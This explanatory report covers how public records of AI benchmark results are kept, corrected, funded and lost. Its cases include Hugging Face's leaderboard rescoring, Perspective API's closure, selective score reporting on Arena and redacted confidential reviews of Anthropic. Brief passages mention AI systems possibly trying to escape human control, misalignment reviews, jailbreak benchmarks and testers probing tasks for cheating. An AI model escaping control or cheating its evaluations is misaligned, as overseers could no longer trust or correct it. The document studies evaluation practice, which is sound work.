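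In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard with harder ones. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that two million people had visited the leaderboard in the previous year and describes contamination as a growing problem. The new tests made the ranking useful again, but the record of scores on the old tests ended, and older models had to be retested to appear beside new ones.

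The new version had a serious fault of its own. One of its tests, MATH-Hard, consisted of 1,324 difficult problems from school and university-level maths. The leaderboard's software looked for the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct.", converted the answer into a mathematical expression and compared it with the official one. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains how each step could fail:

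- **Finding the answer.** A model that wrote "So it's 1/9" got no credit, because it had not used the required sentence.
- **Converting it.** The software could not read some intervals, matrices and percentages.
- **Comparing it.** The software treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

Users noticed the problem before the company fixed it. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes passed on a comment from someone who had read the model's raw answers and found correct ones marked invalid. A member of the leaderboard's team replied that the model had not followed the format of the worked examples. This was true, but it meant the test partly measured whether models copied a sentence.

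In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced its marking software and re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted since June. The average model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 points. Scores for models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in a box that the old software couldn't read. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. Some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, although the top four stayed where they were. People who chose a model for its maths score before February were therefore relying partly on how it formatted its answers.

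This was a good correction, and few records of AI results have attempted one on this scale. It needed one organisation that controlled the marking and was willing to redo thousands of results. But it did not make the scores easy for outsiders to check. In a forum thread, *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user ran the public test software on one of Nvidia's maths models, got different numbers, and asked which version and settings the leaderboard had used. In *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Tairc draws on the rescoring to argue that a leaderboard should tie each result to the version of the marking software that produced it.

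One month after the rescoring, Hugging Face retired the leaderboard. The employee who posts as burtenshaw announced on 14 March 2025 that it was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several leaderboards run by other groups. The stated reason was that sharing the work would be more sustainable than "leaning on a single company to evaluate all LLMs". The argument was sensible and the workload was real, but the replacements did not do the same job. One angry commenter pointed out that independent developers had lost the place where they could compare their models with everyone else's, and suggested charging for the largest models, which cost the most to test.

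The old leaderboard has also confused people, since a ranking with no new entries can easily look current. Coursera's explainer and Codesota's list of alternatives to Papers with Code both presented it as a working resource in spring 2026, more than a year after its retirement.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, handled a similar ending more carefully. In a notice on its *Leaderboards* site, Ai2 gave no reason but told visitors that it would archive the site at the end of April 2025, stop taking submissions and continue to show past results.

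### When the measuring instrument disappears

A lasting record needs both the scores and a way to run the tool that produced them. Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, rates how "toxic" a piece of text is on a scale from 0 to 1. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Researchers adopted it because it was free, fast and easy to use, and it became part of Stanford's HELM benchmark, among others. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026.

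Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 18 were critiques of it. The other 223 divide as follows:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to compare with other toxicity detectors | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To study online discussion | 50 |
| To filter toxic text out of training data | 29 |

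If a developer uses Perspective both to remove text from a model's training data and to grade the model, the grade can't reveal Perspective's mistakes. For example, other researchers have shown that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English. A model trained on less of that dialect because of the filter might get a better toxicity score.

Jigsaw also retrained the service from time to time without letting users choose a fixed version. In a 2023 experiment described by Hartmann and colleagues, Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of the service to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity ranking. A researcher who compared a new model's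 score with an older published one could have mistaken Jigsaw's update for progress in AI safety.

After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat these measurements or put a new model on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have saved what they could by releasing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They left out the texts for legal and privacy reasons, so users have to find the original datasets, some of which may have lost entries. The release also can't restore the scores that earlier versions of Perspective gave.

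When Jigsaw closed the service, it said, "As AI capabilities evolve, we are setting our sights on new challenges." The closure did damage because many researchers had relied on a tool that only Jigsaw could run. Still, a company is entitled to stop offering a free service, and this one had well-known faults. Jigsaw also gave notice, which Meta did not do before closing Papers with Code.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a research field should own the instruments it depends on, and they propose ten requirements for a replacement. Seven would apply to almost any measuring tool or record. The tool's operators should record the version behind each result, state what the tool measures and its limits, and report performance separately for each language. They should keep the tool independent of what it evaluates, open its data and workings to outside inspection, and publish audit results and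 the changes they made in response. Funding should come from several institutions, so that losing one would slow the work without ending it. For toxicity and other disputed concepts, the other three requirements are to take context into account, show how much people disagree, and involve the communities affected.

Hartmann and colleagues make a strong case that depending on one company was risky, but a weaker one that their proposed replacement is practical. They don't estimate its cost, and they acknowledge that there is no durable way to pay for such a system. Jan Batzner of Every Eval Ever also co-wrote the paper, which cites that project's schema as a way to meet the first requirement.

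### Why they ended

| | Host | End | Reason the host gave | Likely main cause | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with Code | Meta | July 2025, no notice | None reported | Host's priorities changed | Copies of the data; a revival at a new address |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Hugging Face | March 2025 | Better to share the work | Workload, perhaps with ageing tests | An old ranking that others still recommend |
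| Ai2 Leaderboards | Ai2 | April 2025, with notice | None in the notice | Unknown | Past results, under Ai2's plan |
| Perspective API | Google Jigsaw | December 2026, with notice | "New challenges" | Host's priorities changed | Saved scores, but no working tool |

Changed priorities best explain the two largest losses. Meta and Google could easily have afforded to keep these services running, but neither company depended on its service for its main business. Their decisions to stop had little to do with how many people used the services.

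Worn-out tests are a different problem, because a record can continue if its host replaces them and keeps the old results. Hugging Face replaced its tests in 2024. Worn-out tests may have contributed to the leaderboard's retirement nine months later, but burtenshaw's announcement mentions only the burden on one company. Closing a ranking is reasonable when its tests are no longer very informative, and better than leaving it up to mislead users.

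None of the four hosts said it had run out of money or staff, but that doesn't rule out a shortage within the team responsible. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is unable to spare two engineers or has lost interest. This matters for preventing future closures, because a grant might solve a shortage but would do little about a lack of interest.

### Records that lasted

Dynabench, a platform where people try to write questions that AI models get wrong, also began inside Meta. In 2022 Meta transferred it to MLCommons, a nonprofit industry group that runs AI benchmarks. A project can survive a change in its host's priorities if another organisation is willing to take it on. Hartmann and colleagues want professional societies to set up a permanent body that could take over other retired projects. It is not publicly known whether anyone offered to take over Papers with Code before July 2025.

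HELM has also lasted. Stanford researchers started it in 2022, and its files were still complete enough in 2026 for Batzner and colleagues to check their reruns against them. We can't infer from this how many new models Stanford will add. At the end of December, HELM will also lose its original method of scoring toxicity, which depends on Perspective.

We can't tell from these cases how often public records of AI results fail. People write about the closure of a famous website, but a small leaderboard that a graduate student stops updating may disappear without anyone recording it. Records that quietly continue also attract little attention. The four that ended were unusually large and well known, and companies hosted three, so we can't judge from them whether universities or nonprofits do better. To find out, someone would need to list the records that existed in, say, 2020 and check what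 happened to each.

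## Who gains from a shared record, and who would pay for it?

Meta and Google closed services that they could afford to keep and that many people outside the companies relied on. Economists have a standard explanation for why a widely used service can be worth little to the organisation that pays for it.

### The public-good argument

Paul Samuelson set out the theory of public goods in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). Only one person can eat a given loaf of bread, so each buyer compares its price with their own benefit. Everyone can use a public good at once, so the right comparison is between its cost and the total benefit to all its users. Samuelson also explained why a market would not produce this comparison. If people had to pay in proportion to their benefit, each would have a reason to understate it.

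For a record that costs c and has N users who each gain b:

worth building if N × b > c

not worth building alone if b < c

A shared record often benefits its users by more than it costs to run, even though no single user gains enough to justify paying for it alone. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 50 organisations would each gain $30,000 a year from a record that costs $400,000 a year to run. Together they would gain $1.5 million a year, almost four times the cost, but any one of them that paid the whole bill would lose $370,000 a year.

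If the 50 organisations split the bill equally, each would pay $8,000 and come out $22,000 ahead. But an organisation that refused to pay would still get its $30,000 benefit, and the other 49 would each owe only about $163 more. The record could still be funded if many refused. Fourteen payers would each owe $28,571 and come out slightly ahead, while thirteen would each lose money. So the record needs 14 organisations willing to pay, but each of the 50 would prefer to be among the 36 that don't. A pledge that takes effect only when enough others have signed protects organisations from paying for a record that never gets built, but they would still be tempted to wait for others to sign.

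In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson examined when groups overcome this problem. Small groups do better than large ones, partly because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. Sometimes one member benefits enough to pay the whole cost, and the others use the result for free. Groups can also offer rewards that only contributors receive, which Olson called selective incentives.

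A single large payer can keep a record running, but the record then depends on that payer's priorities. Suppose one more organisation joins the example and gains $500,000 a year. It can pay the record's full yearly cost of $400,000 and still be $100,000 ahead. If its priorities change and its gain falls to $300,000, it would be $100,000 a year better off closing the record, but the other 50 organisations would together lose $1.5 million a year. Papers with Code may have ended this way, although nobody outside Meta knows what the site was worth to the company.

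### What repeated testing costs

Much of the benefit of a shared record would be that people could run fewer tests. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the best public figures on their cost. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind Every Eval Ever, and the coalition has an interest in persuading people to share results.

One of its main examples is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), an academic ranking of AI agents. HAL spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 task attempts at a little under $2 each. The researcher Ndzomga then independently reproduced the work for $46,000.

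The cost of a test depends on what the system has to do. The table gives the cost of evaluating one system. Its last column shows the highest figure multiplied by eight to allow for repeated runs, because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

| Benchmark | Task | One run | Eight runs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | 42 sets of text questions | $85 to $10,926 for commercial models | about $87,000 |
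| GAIA | Questions that require tools | $7.80 to $2,829 | about $23,000 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 | about $44,000 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 | about $76,000 |

Repeating HAL's whole set of tests eight times would cost about $320,000. HAL has paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

Question-and-answer tests are easier to make cheaper than agent tests or benchmarks that require training a model. Researchers found they could cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and get nearly the same ranking, because a small share of the questions accounts for most of the measured difference between models. The best comparable saving for agent tests is a factor of 2 to 3.5, and there is no general method for cutting the cost of benchmarks that require training. Sharing results therefore matters most for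 the newest and most expensive tests.

Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist all paying for overlapping tests. If all four ran HAL's full set, they would spend $160,000 on results that one of them could have bought for $40,000. In practice the overlap is smaller, since an academic group may reproduce only part of the set and a journalist may check only a few scores. The article overstates the savings from reuse when it estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shortening tests combined. Using a result twice halves the cost, and the article's own figures for agents show that shortening a test can save at least as much. The estimate is more convincing for benchmarks that involve training, which can't be shortened.

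Some repetition is also worth paying for, because an auditor who copies a developer's score has not checked it. But an auditor with the developer's full logs could repeat only a sample of the tests and spend the rest of the budget on new questions.

Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in Every Eval Ever as of May 2026 would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They call this conservative because it leaves out agents, reasoning models, failed attempts, repeated runs and human labelling, some of which could multiply the total many times. But this is the cost of replacing the results, which may be more than they are worth, since nobody would pay to rerun many of the older ones.

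An organisation that has run a test has already paid for the most expensive part of a shared record, and it can share the logs for a tiny fraction of what the test cost. Many organisations still don't share them, so the price of testing can't fully explain why shared records are rare.

### When somebody does pay

Several free records exist, though there would be hardly any if the public-good argument were literally true. Most of them fit Olson's exceptions. Meta alone paid for Papers with Code for more than five years. Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which drew visitors to the company's site. Donors support the ARC Prize Foundation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute helped create Inspect Evals, a free collection of tests.

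As a selective incentive, Every Eval Ever lets people who make significant contributions become co-authors, and the paper by Batzner and colleagues has 48. Academics value co-authorship, but it is of little use to a company that sells models.

The companies with the most money form a small group, which by Olson's reasoning should make cooperation easier. In Every Eval Ever's data, Batzner and colleagues found that five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a leading model at $50 million to $100 million, so even the $320,000 version of HAL's tests would cost less than 1% of one training run. Five such companies could easily pay for a good record, and firms in other industries have pooled money for similar purposes. However, the record would show how their own products performed, and an unfavorable result could cost one of them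 far more than its share of the funding.

The simple formula assumes that every user gains from the record, but some would lose from a complete one. For them b is negative, and they won't join however the cost is divided.

### Developers choose which scores appear

A developer usually tests many versions of a model before releasing one, and outsiders see only some of the results. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking now called Arena, gave researchers a rare opportunity to observe this. Visitors to its website type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. On Arena's scale:

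probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^−((score of A − score of B) / 400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the time, ignoring ties. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the data came from Arena's public releases. The researchers also collected 5,800 contests directly from the website between January and March 2025, which included unnamed models that had not been released. In that sample they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for images, for a total of 43. The startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

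Developers could keep the results of these private tests to themselves and publish the version they preferred. This can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score contains some luck, because it depends on which visitors voted and what they asked. If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the best of several equal versions will on average score:

true score + k × standard error

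The value of k is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. A developer that tested 27 identical models and reported the best result would therefore overstate its score by about two standard errors.

The team tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 such copies would score about 22 points above their average by chance. That is a small difference in quality, equivalent to winning 53% of contests instead of 50%, but it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

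In a second experiment, the team submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which its developers had considered releasing. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap probably reflected a real difference in quality, so choosing the better version would have been a sensible decision as well as a way to get a higher score.

Arena's operators rejected much of the paper in a public response. They said that all developers were welcome to submit more models, that they published a score only for the model a developer released, and that the paper's simulation treated real differences in quality as luck. They also disputed its figures for open models, which they put at about 41% of the total. This last dispute is partly about definitions. Singh and colleagues attributed 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models with downloadable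 weights that were otherwise less open. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

The operators' point about luck is partly right. The lucky part of the earlier score should disappear if the published score uses only votes cast after the developer has made its choice, but some of it remains if votes from the private test are included. New votes do not help when the model on the leaderboard differs from the one people can use. Shortly before the paper appeared, Meta got a high ranking with a version of Llama 4 different from the one it had released for download.

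Many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in unusually few contests. They disclose all this. Their connection to Cohere is a reason to read their interpretation carefully, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on that interpretation.

For a cumulative record, the missing results matter even if every published score is fair, because a reader who sees one score can't tell whether the developer tried one version or 27. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish every score, including private ones, and limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. Developers would probably resist, because a private test lets them find out that a model is bad without telling their competitors. Publishing only the number of versions tested would reveal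 much less but still help readers judge how selectively developers had published their scores.

The study also found that published models could be dropped from Arena's contests without an announcement. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 published models had almost stopped appearing. Later models then have fewer direct comparisons with earlier ones, which makes the scores less reliable over time.

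Arena also shows that the benefits of a free resource can be uneven. Volunteers supply the requests and votes, and developers use them to learn what people ask and which answers they like. By the paper's estimates, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. When the researchers trained a small model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. The large developers therefore have good reasons to support a site like this, but they value the data most, and a static archive of old scores would not supply it.

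### Evaluators that sell their results

Arena began in 2023 as an academic project at Berkeley and became a company in 2025. It raised $100 million that year and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to model developers and other businesses. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on quality, speed and price, publishes its main rankings for free and sells private testing and subscriptions to more detailed research.

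These companies weaken the claim that nobody will pay for evaluation, because customers do pay when the seller can withhold part of the product from those who don't. The free rankings attract an audience, and customers pay for the details, private tests or advice. Batzner and colleagues list Artificial Analysis among the main public sources of evaluation results, so commercial evaluators supply a good deal of what is public.

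Evaluation companies have the least reason to give away the detailed data that a cumulative record needs most. If Artificial Analysis released every answer from every model with an open licence, a competitor could build the same rankings without paying for the tests. Arena's votes and conversations are valuable to developers for the same reason. A free record containing only headline scores would threaten these companies less and might even send them customers.

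An evaluator that sells tests to the developers it ranks also has a conflict of interest. It has a strong reason to be fair, because it would lose its audience if it lost its reputation for fairness. But outsiders can check whether it is fair only if it publishes enough of the underlying data, which brings back the commercial problem.

### Testing under confidentiality

Some of the most informative evaluations are never made available, either free or for sale. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. It wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster and how much of any change came from using AI in the research. It concluded that the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled.

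METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and said this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and had the right to tell readers when they rested on redacted evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some omissions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

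Money doesn't explain why METR accepts these terms. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). It does get free use of the models it tests, and it needs the companies' permission to see anything internal. Because it had permission to read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report as well as the public one, METR could say that the public version understated the acceleration.

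Confidentiality does not always lead to redaction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto its publication. The company removed nothing and prompted only minor changes. But the review was relatively light and relied only on the company's internal report. Two cases can't establish a pattern, though evaluators who see more sensitive material could plausibly publish a smaller share of it.

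Public reports can also leave out evidence without redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no redactions in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the company had asked METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including Anthropic's own tests for AI research. A shared database could store the published summaries of the results, but nobody could use them to repeat the tests or compare another company's model.

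Government testers also depend on companies' cooperation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. In a written answer on 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), a minister said that the AI Security Institute still tests the most capable models before release and has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic. Both accounts can be true if the institute tests most leading models but not all. The minister promised to publish details of new technical standards but did not promise to publish test results. An institute that relies on companies' goodwill probably has to consider whether it would lose access to the next model by publishing an unwelcome score.

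### Good reasons to withhold, and what could still be shared

Contamination is a good reason to hide a test's questions but not its scores. An evaluator can submit a score and its settings to Every Eval Ever and leave out the optional file of individual answers. Outsiders then can't check the marking. Evaluators could make much of that checking possible by releasing the questions after they retire the test, when leaks no longer matter.

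Other tests are dangerous to publish because of the models' answers. If an evaluation measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a successful response might itself be useful to an attacker. Releasing only the score removes most of that danger, but a precise ranking of downloadable models could still help an attacker choose one. In such cases an evaluator could report a broad level instead. The schema of Batzner and colleagues already accepts levels such as "low", "medium" and "high" in place of a number.

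Trade secrets are harder to accommodate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives commercially sensitive information about computing and training as one reason the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Its solution is to let outside evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Publishing scores while withholding the questions would not have solved the problem in METR's case, because the redactions limited how precisely METR could state its own estimates.

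Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside judgment is a poor substitute for published evidence at this stage. Auditing works when everyone agrees on what to measure and how, but researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. They can't develop good standards if they have to rely on judgments whose basis they can't examine. This is a strong objection to treating confidential reviews as sufficient, though METR's discovery about the August report shows that they can still be useful.

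Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report in November 2026. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He pointed out that the company could keep information from competitors and still share it with a parliamentary committee.

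Byrne's proposal would improve scrutiny but add nothing to a public record. Releasing training details after a fixed delay might be better for both. Details of how Anthropic trained its models in 2026 will probably be worth much less to competitors in a few years, but researchers could still use them to check METR's estimate. White did not offer a release date in the letter.

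## Why is upkeep poorly rewarded, and how much work is it?

An organisation that agrees to publish its evaluation results still needs people to keep them usable. Software changes, users report mistakes, and someone has to decide whether a complaint is right and what to do about the old scores. A company can pay employees to do this for as long as it wants. At universities, where many benchmarks begin, upkeep competes with work that does more for a researcher's career.

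### What earns academic credit

Universities and funders judge researchers largely by their papers and citations. One common measure is the h-index: a researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Someone who releases a benchmark can publish a paper about it, which the benchmark's users will cite. Users go on citing that paper long after its release, and a person who fixes the benchmark's hundredth bug gets no paper for the work.

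Many researchers complain that upkeep is poorly rewarded, but there is less direct evidence than one might expect. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) matched people who contributed code to research papers with the papers' listed authors. In about 29% of 19,900 papers, at least one code contributor did not match any listed author. When the team checked 200 such contributors by hand, 39% were not authors, 30.5% were probably authors whom the software had failed to recognise, and the rest were unclear.

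Researchers who contributed code to all their papers had an h-index 62% lower than those who never did, after adjusting for the number of papers. Much of that gap probably reflects seniority. About 70% of first authors contributed code, compared with 8% of last authors, and in many fields the first author is a junior researcher and the last author runs the group. Among people who were usually first authors, the gap was only 22%, and those who coded occasionally had a higher h-index than those who never coded. The study excluded projects whose code was still changing more than 90 days after publication, so it measures the credit for writing research code and leaves out most people who keep code working for years.

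### Thirty-one safety benchmarks

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined the code behind AI safety tests. The team searched for every benchmark paper from November 2022 to November 2024 on three topics: prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads), jailbreaks (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and hallucination. They found 31 and compared them with 382 other papers on the same topics. They used software to rate the quality of the code. Two doctoral researchers then separately followed each benchmark's instructions, with up to four hours to get its examples running, and the team kept the better of the two results. The testing took more than 220 hours.

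Only 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran without changes. Seven had no code to run. Of the 24 that did, half ran as supplied, nine ran after repairs, and three did not run at all. For the benchmarks that worked, setting up and running the examples still took about two hours on average. The most common faults were mismatched software library versions and file paths that did not exist on the tester's computer.

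Repairs can also make results harder to compare. Six of the benchmarks had trouble with OpenAI's Python library, which changed its commands in version 1.0. Four used the old commands without specifying a library version, and two mixed old and new commands. One tester rewrote the commands, while the other added code to make the old ones work. Both methods worked, but if two papers used different repairs, they would report scores under the same benchmark name, and readers couldn't tell from the scores which repair each had used.

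It is unclear whether authors who keep their code working are rewarded with more citations. Chu and colleagues measured citations per day since release. Papers whose code ran without changes had significantly more than papers with no accessible code, but papers whose code needed repairs did not differ significantly from either group. An author deciding whether to spend a weekend fixing old code would care most about the comparison between code that ran at once and code that needed repairs.

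Neither the standard ratings of code quality nor the measures of maintenance correlated significantly with citations. The sample included only 27 public repositories, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The h-index of a paper's most prominent author correlated strongly with citations per day (0.71). Well-known researchers may attract more attention, produce better benchmarks, or both.

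Chu and colleagues blame incentives for poor upkeep. Peer reviewers don't assess the code and citation counts don't reflect its quality, so researchers aren't penalized for neglecting it. The neglect hurts users, who are often early in their careers and have little influence over what universities reward. Hartmann and colleagues, who studied the closure of Perspective API, also think that research fields undervalue infrastructure work.

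Credit doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though, because benchmark authors in this study took better care of their code than other researchers did. Of the benchmark papers, 87% had an accessible repository, compared with 44% of the others. Benchmark authors changed their code more often, and it scored slightly better on a standard test of programming style. They also seemed to answer users faster, although that result depended on which benchmarks the study included.

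One likely reason is that a benchmark is useful only if other people can run it, whereas researchers can cite a new method for its idea alone. Some authors presumably also care about their work after it has stopped helping their careers. But the groups did not differ significantly in how recently anyone had changed the code, so benchmark authors may do more work around the release without continuing for longer. Some research code receives almost no attention after release. *SemRepo* (2026), a database that links code to papers, includes repositories with 20 to 50 recorded issues, none of them closed.

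### Did researchers share less code in 2025?

Outsiders can't repair code that its authors never release. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, report that code sharing fell in 2025, after several years of growth, at five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences. They used a language model to search the accepted papers from 2021 to 2025 for links to code, then downloaded the repositories and checked whether they contained code for training or testing the paper's model.

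The table gives the shares implied by their counts. The earlier figure is for 2024, except for ICCV, which takes place every two years.

| Conference | Papers with training code | Papers with training or test code |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 43% → 39% | 46% → 44% |
| ICCV | 46% → 35% | 48% → 41% |
| ICLR | 49% → 47% | 53% → 53% |
| ICML | 41% → 39% | 44% → 44% |
| NeurIPS | 47% → 36% | 51% → 49% |

The share with training code fell at all five conferences. The share with either kind of code did not really change at ICLR or ICML, and only ICCV had a large drop. Timing may explain some of the decline. The team collected citation counts in January 2026, weeks after NeurIPS 2025 and about three months after ICCV. If it downloaded the repositories at around the same time, some authors who had promised code may not have released it yet. Repeating the count for the same papers a year later would help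 test this.

Hicsonmez and colleagues also found that papers with public code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it. Sharing code may attract citations, or stronger research groups may be more likely to share. If sharing does attract citations, an author can get that benefit by releasing code once, and the study gives no reason to expect more citations for keeping the code working.

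### What goes wrong after release

Even careful authors can't finish the work before release. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. People reviewed the tasks, language models audited them, and testers looked for ways to cheat. Within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, examined the whole set and found that 28 tasks needed repair. Some had more than one of these faults:

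- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the marking disagreed. One asked the agent to speed up a database query, and the marking software also required the database file to stay identical, byte for byte. The instructions didn't mention this.
- Twelve tasks had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website.
- Eight tasks had problems with their computing environment, such as too little time or memory for even the official solution to run reliably.

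The repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, changed scores by up to 12 points and rankings by up to three places across 19 combinations of model and harness, although the overall order stayed much the same. Five tasks accounted for most of the change. At most 15% of attempts at each had passed before the repair, and more than half passed afterwards, largely because the old marking had rejected valid solutions. The two weakest agents scored lower on the new version. Anyone who keeps a record now has to label scores from 2.0 and 2.1 separately, and may have to rerun older models.

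Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to find suspect tasks and suggest repairs. The agents flagged 35 tasks, 20 of which were among the 28 on the final repair list. That left the maintainers with 15 apparent false alarms to dismiss and eight faulty tasks to find in other ways. These numbers probably overstate how well the agents would do on a fresh benchmark, because the agents' reports helped the maintainers decide what to repair.

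The 12 tasks that broke because of outside changes matter most for estimating the work, because more tasks will break in the same way. Sometimes the failure is hard to notice. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) describes a benchmark for tools that trace the causes of software failures. The benchmark did not specify which version of one library to use, and in one test setup a method stopped analysing the data and returned the input table's columns in their original order. The software scored this as an ordinary answer. The benchmark's maintainers have since fixed the problem.

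Maintainers don't always correct wrong scores. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). On a simulated airline help desk, HAL's general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on the 41 tasks that involved the airline's database. The marking software ran only when a conversation ended in a particular way. The general agent's conversations often ended differently, so only 51% of them were marked and the rest counted as failures. When Liu marked the missing conversations by the same rules, the general agent's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. Liu also found that HAL had counted some model calls twice when calculating costs, so one run that cost $74.99 was listed at $149.98.

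Liu reported the errors on 3 September 2026. Within five weeks HAL's team had reproduced them and added warnings to the site, which is a good response for an academic project, particularly one whose code repository had been archived in July. But by 3 November the scores and costs had not changed. Liu had recalculated them from HAL's saved files without running any models, so the cost of testing can't explain the delay. The maintainers of the customer-service benchmark and its successor had not replied to two other reports Liu filed about those benchmarks.

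### Keeping 90 evaluations working

Inspect Evals shows in unusual detail what upkeep involves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) created the collection for the Inspect AI harness with the Vector Institute in Canada and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that manages it. The collection began in May 2024 with a few examples and had more than 90 evaluations by September 2025.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), written by three of the repository's managers, describes the work. Most of the evaluations come from research papers, and contributors rewrite them for Inspect. A reviewer reads the new code, automatic tests check its parts, and someone runs the evaluation from beginning to end. People also read the logs to make sure that a model failed because a task was hard, not because a tool was broken. Anyone who updates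 an evaluation has to repeat the manual tests.

Contributors also check that a leading model's score is within 5% of the published one. The difference is often larger because many authors don't publish their exact settings, and contributors then have to investigate. To control costs, they may run only part of a test, spending at most $100 or using 10% to 20% of the questions.

That saves money but makes the check much less precise. Suppose a model's true score is 80% and a contributor tries 40 questions, a fifth of a test the size of GPQA-Diamond:

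standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) = 0.063, or 6.3 points

If "within 5%" means within five points, a perfect copy of the test would fail the check about a third of the time by chance. The contributor would then spend time looking for a mistake that doesn't exist. A faulty copy could also pass by luck. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that small samples add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

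Changes to outside software also create work. Some evaluations stopped working when Hugging Face's software moved to version 4.0.0. Other changes can alter an evaluation's results without anyone noticing.

### The autumn 2025 budget

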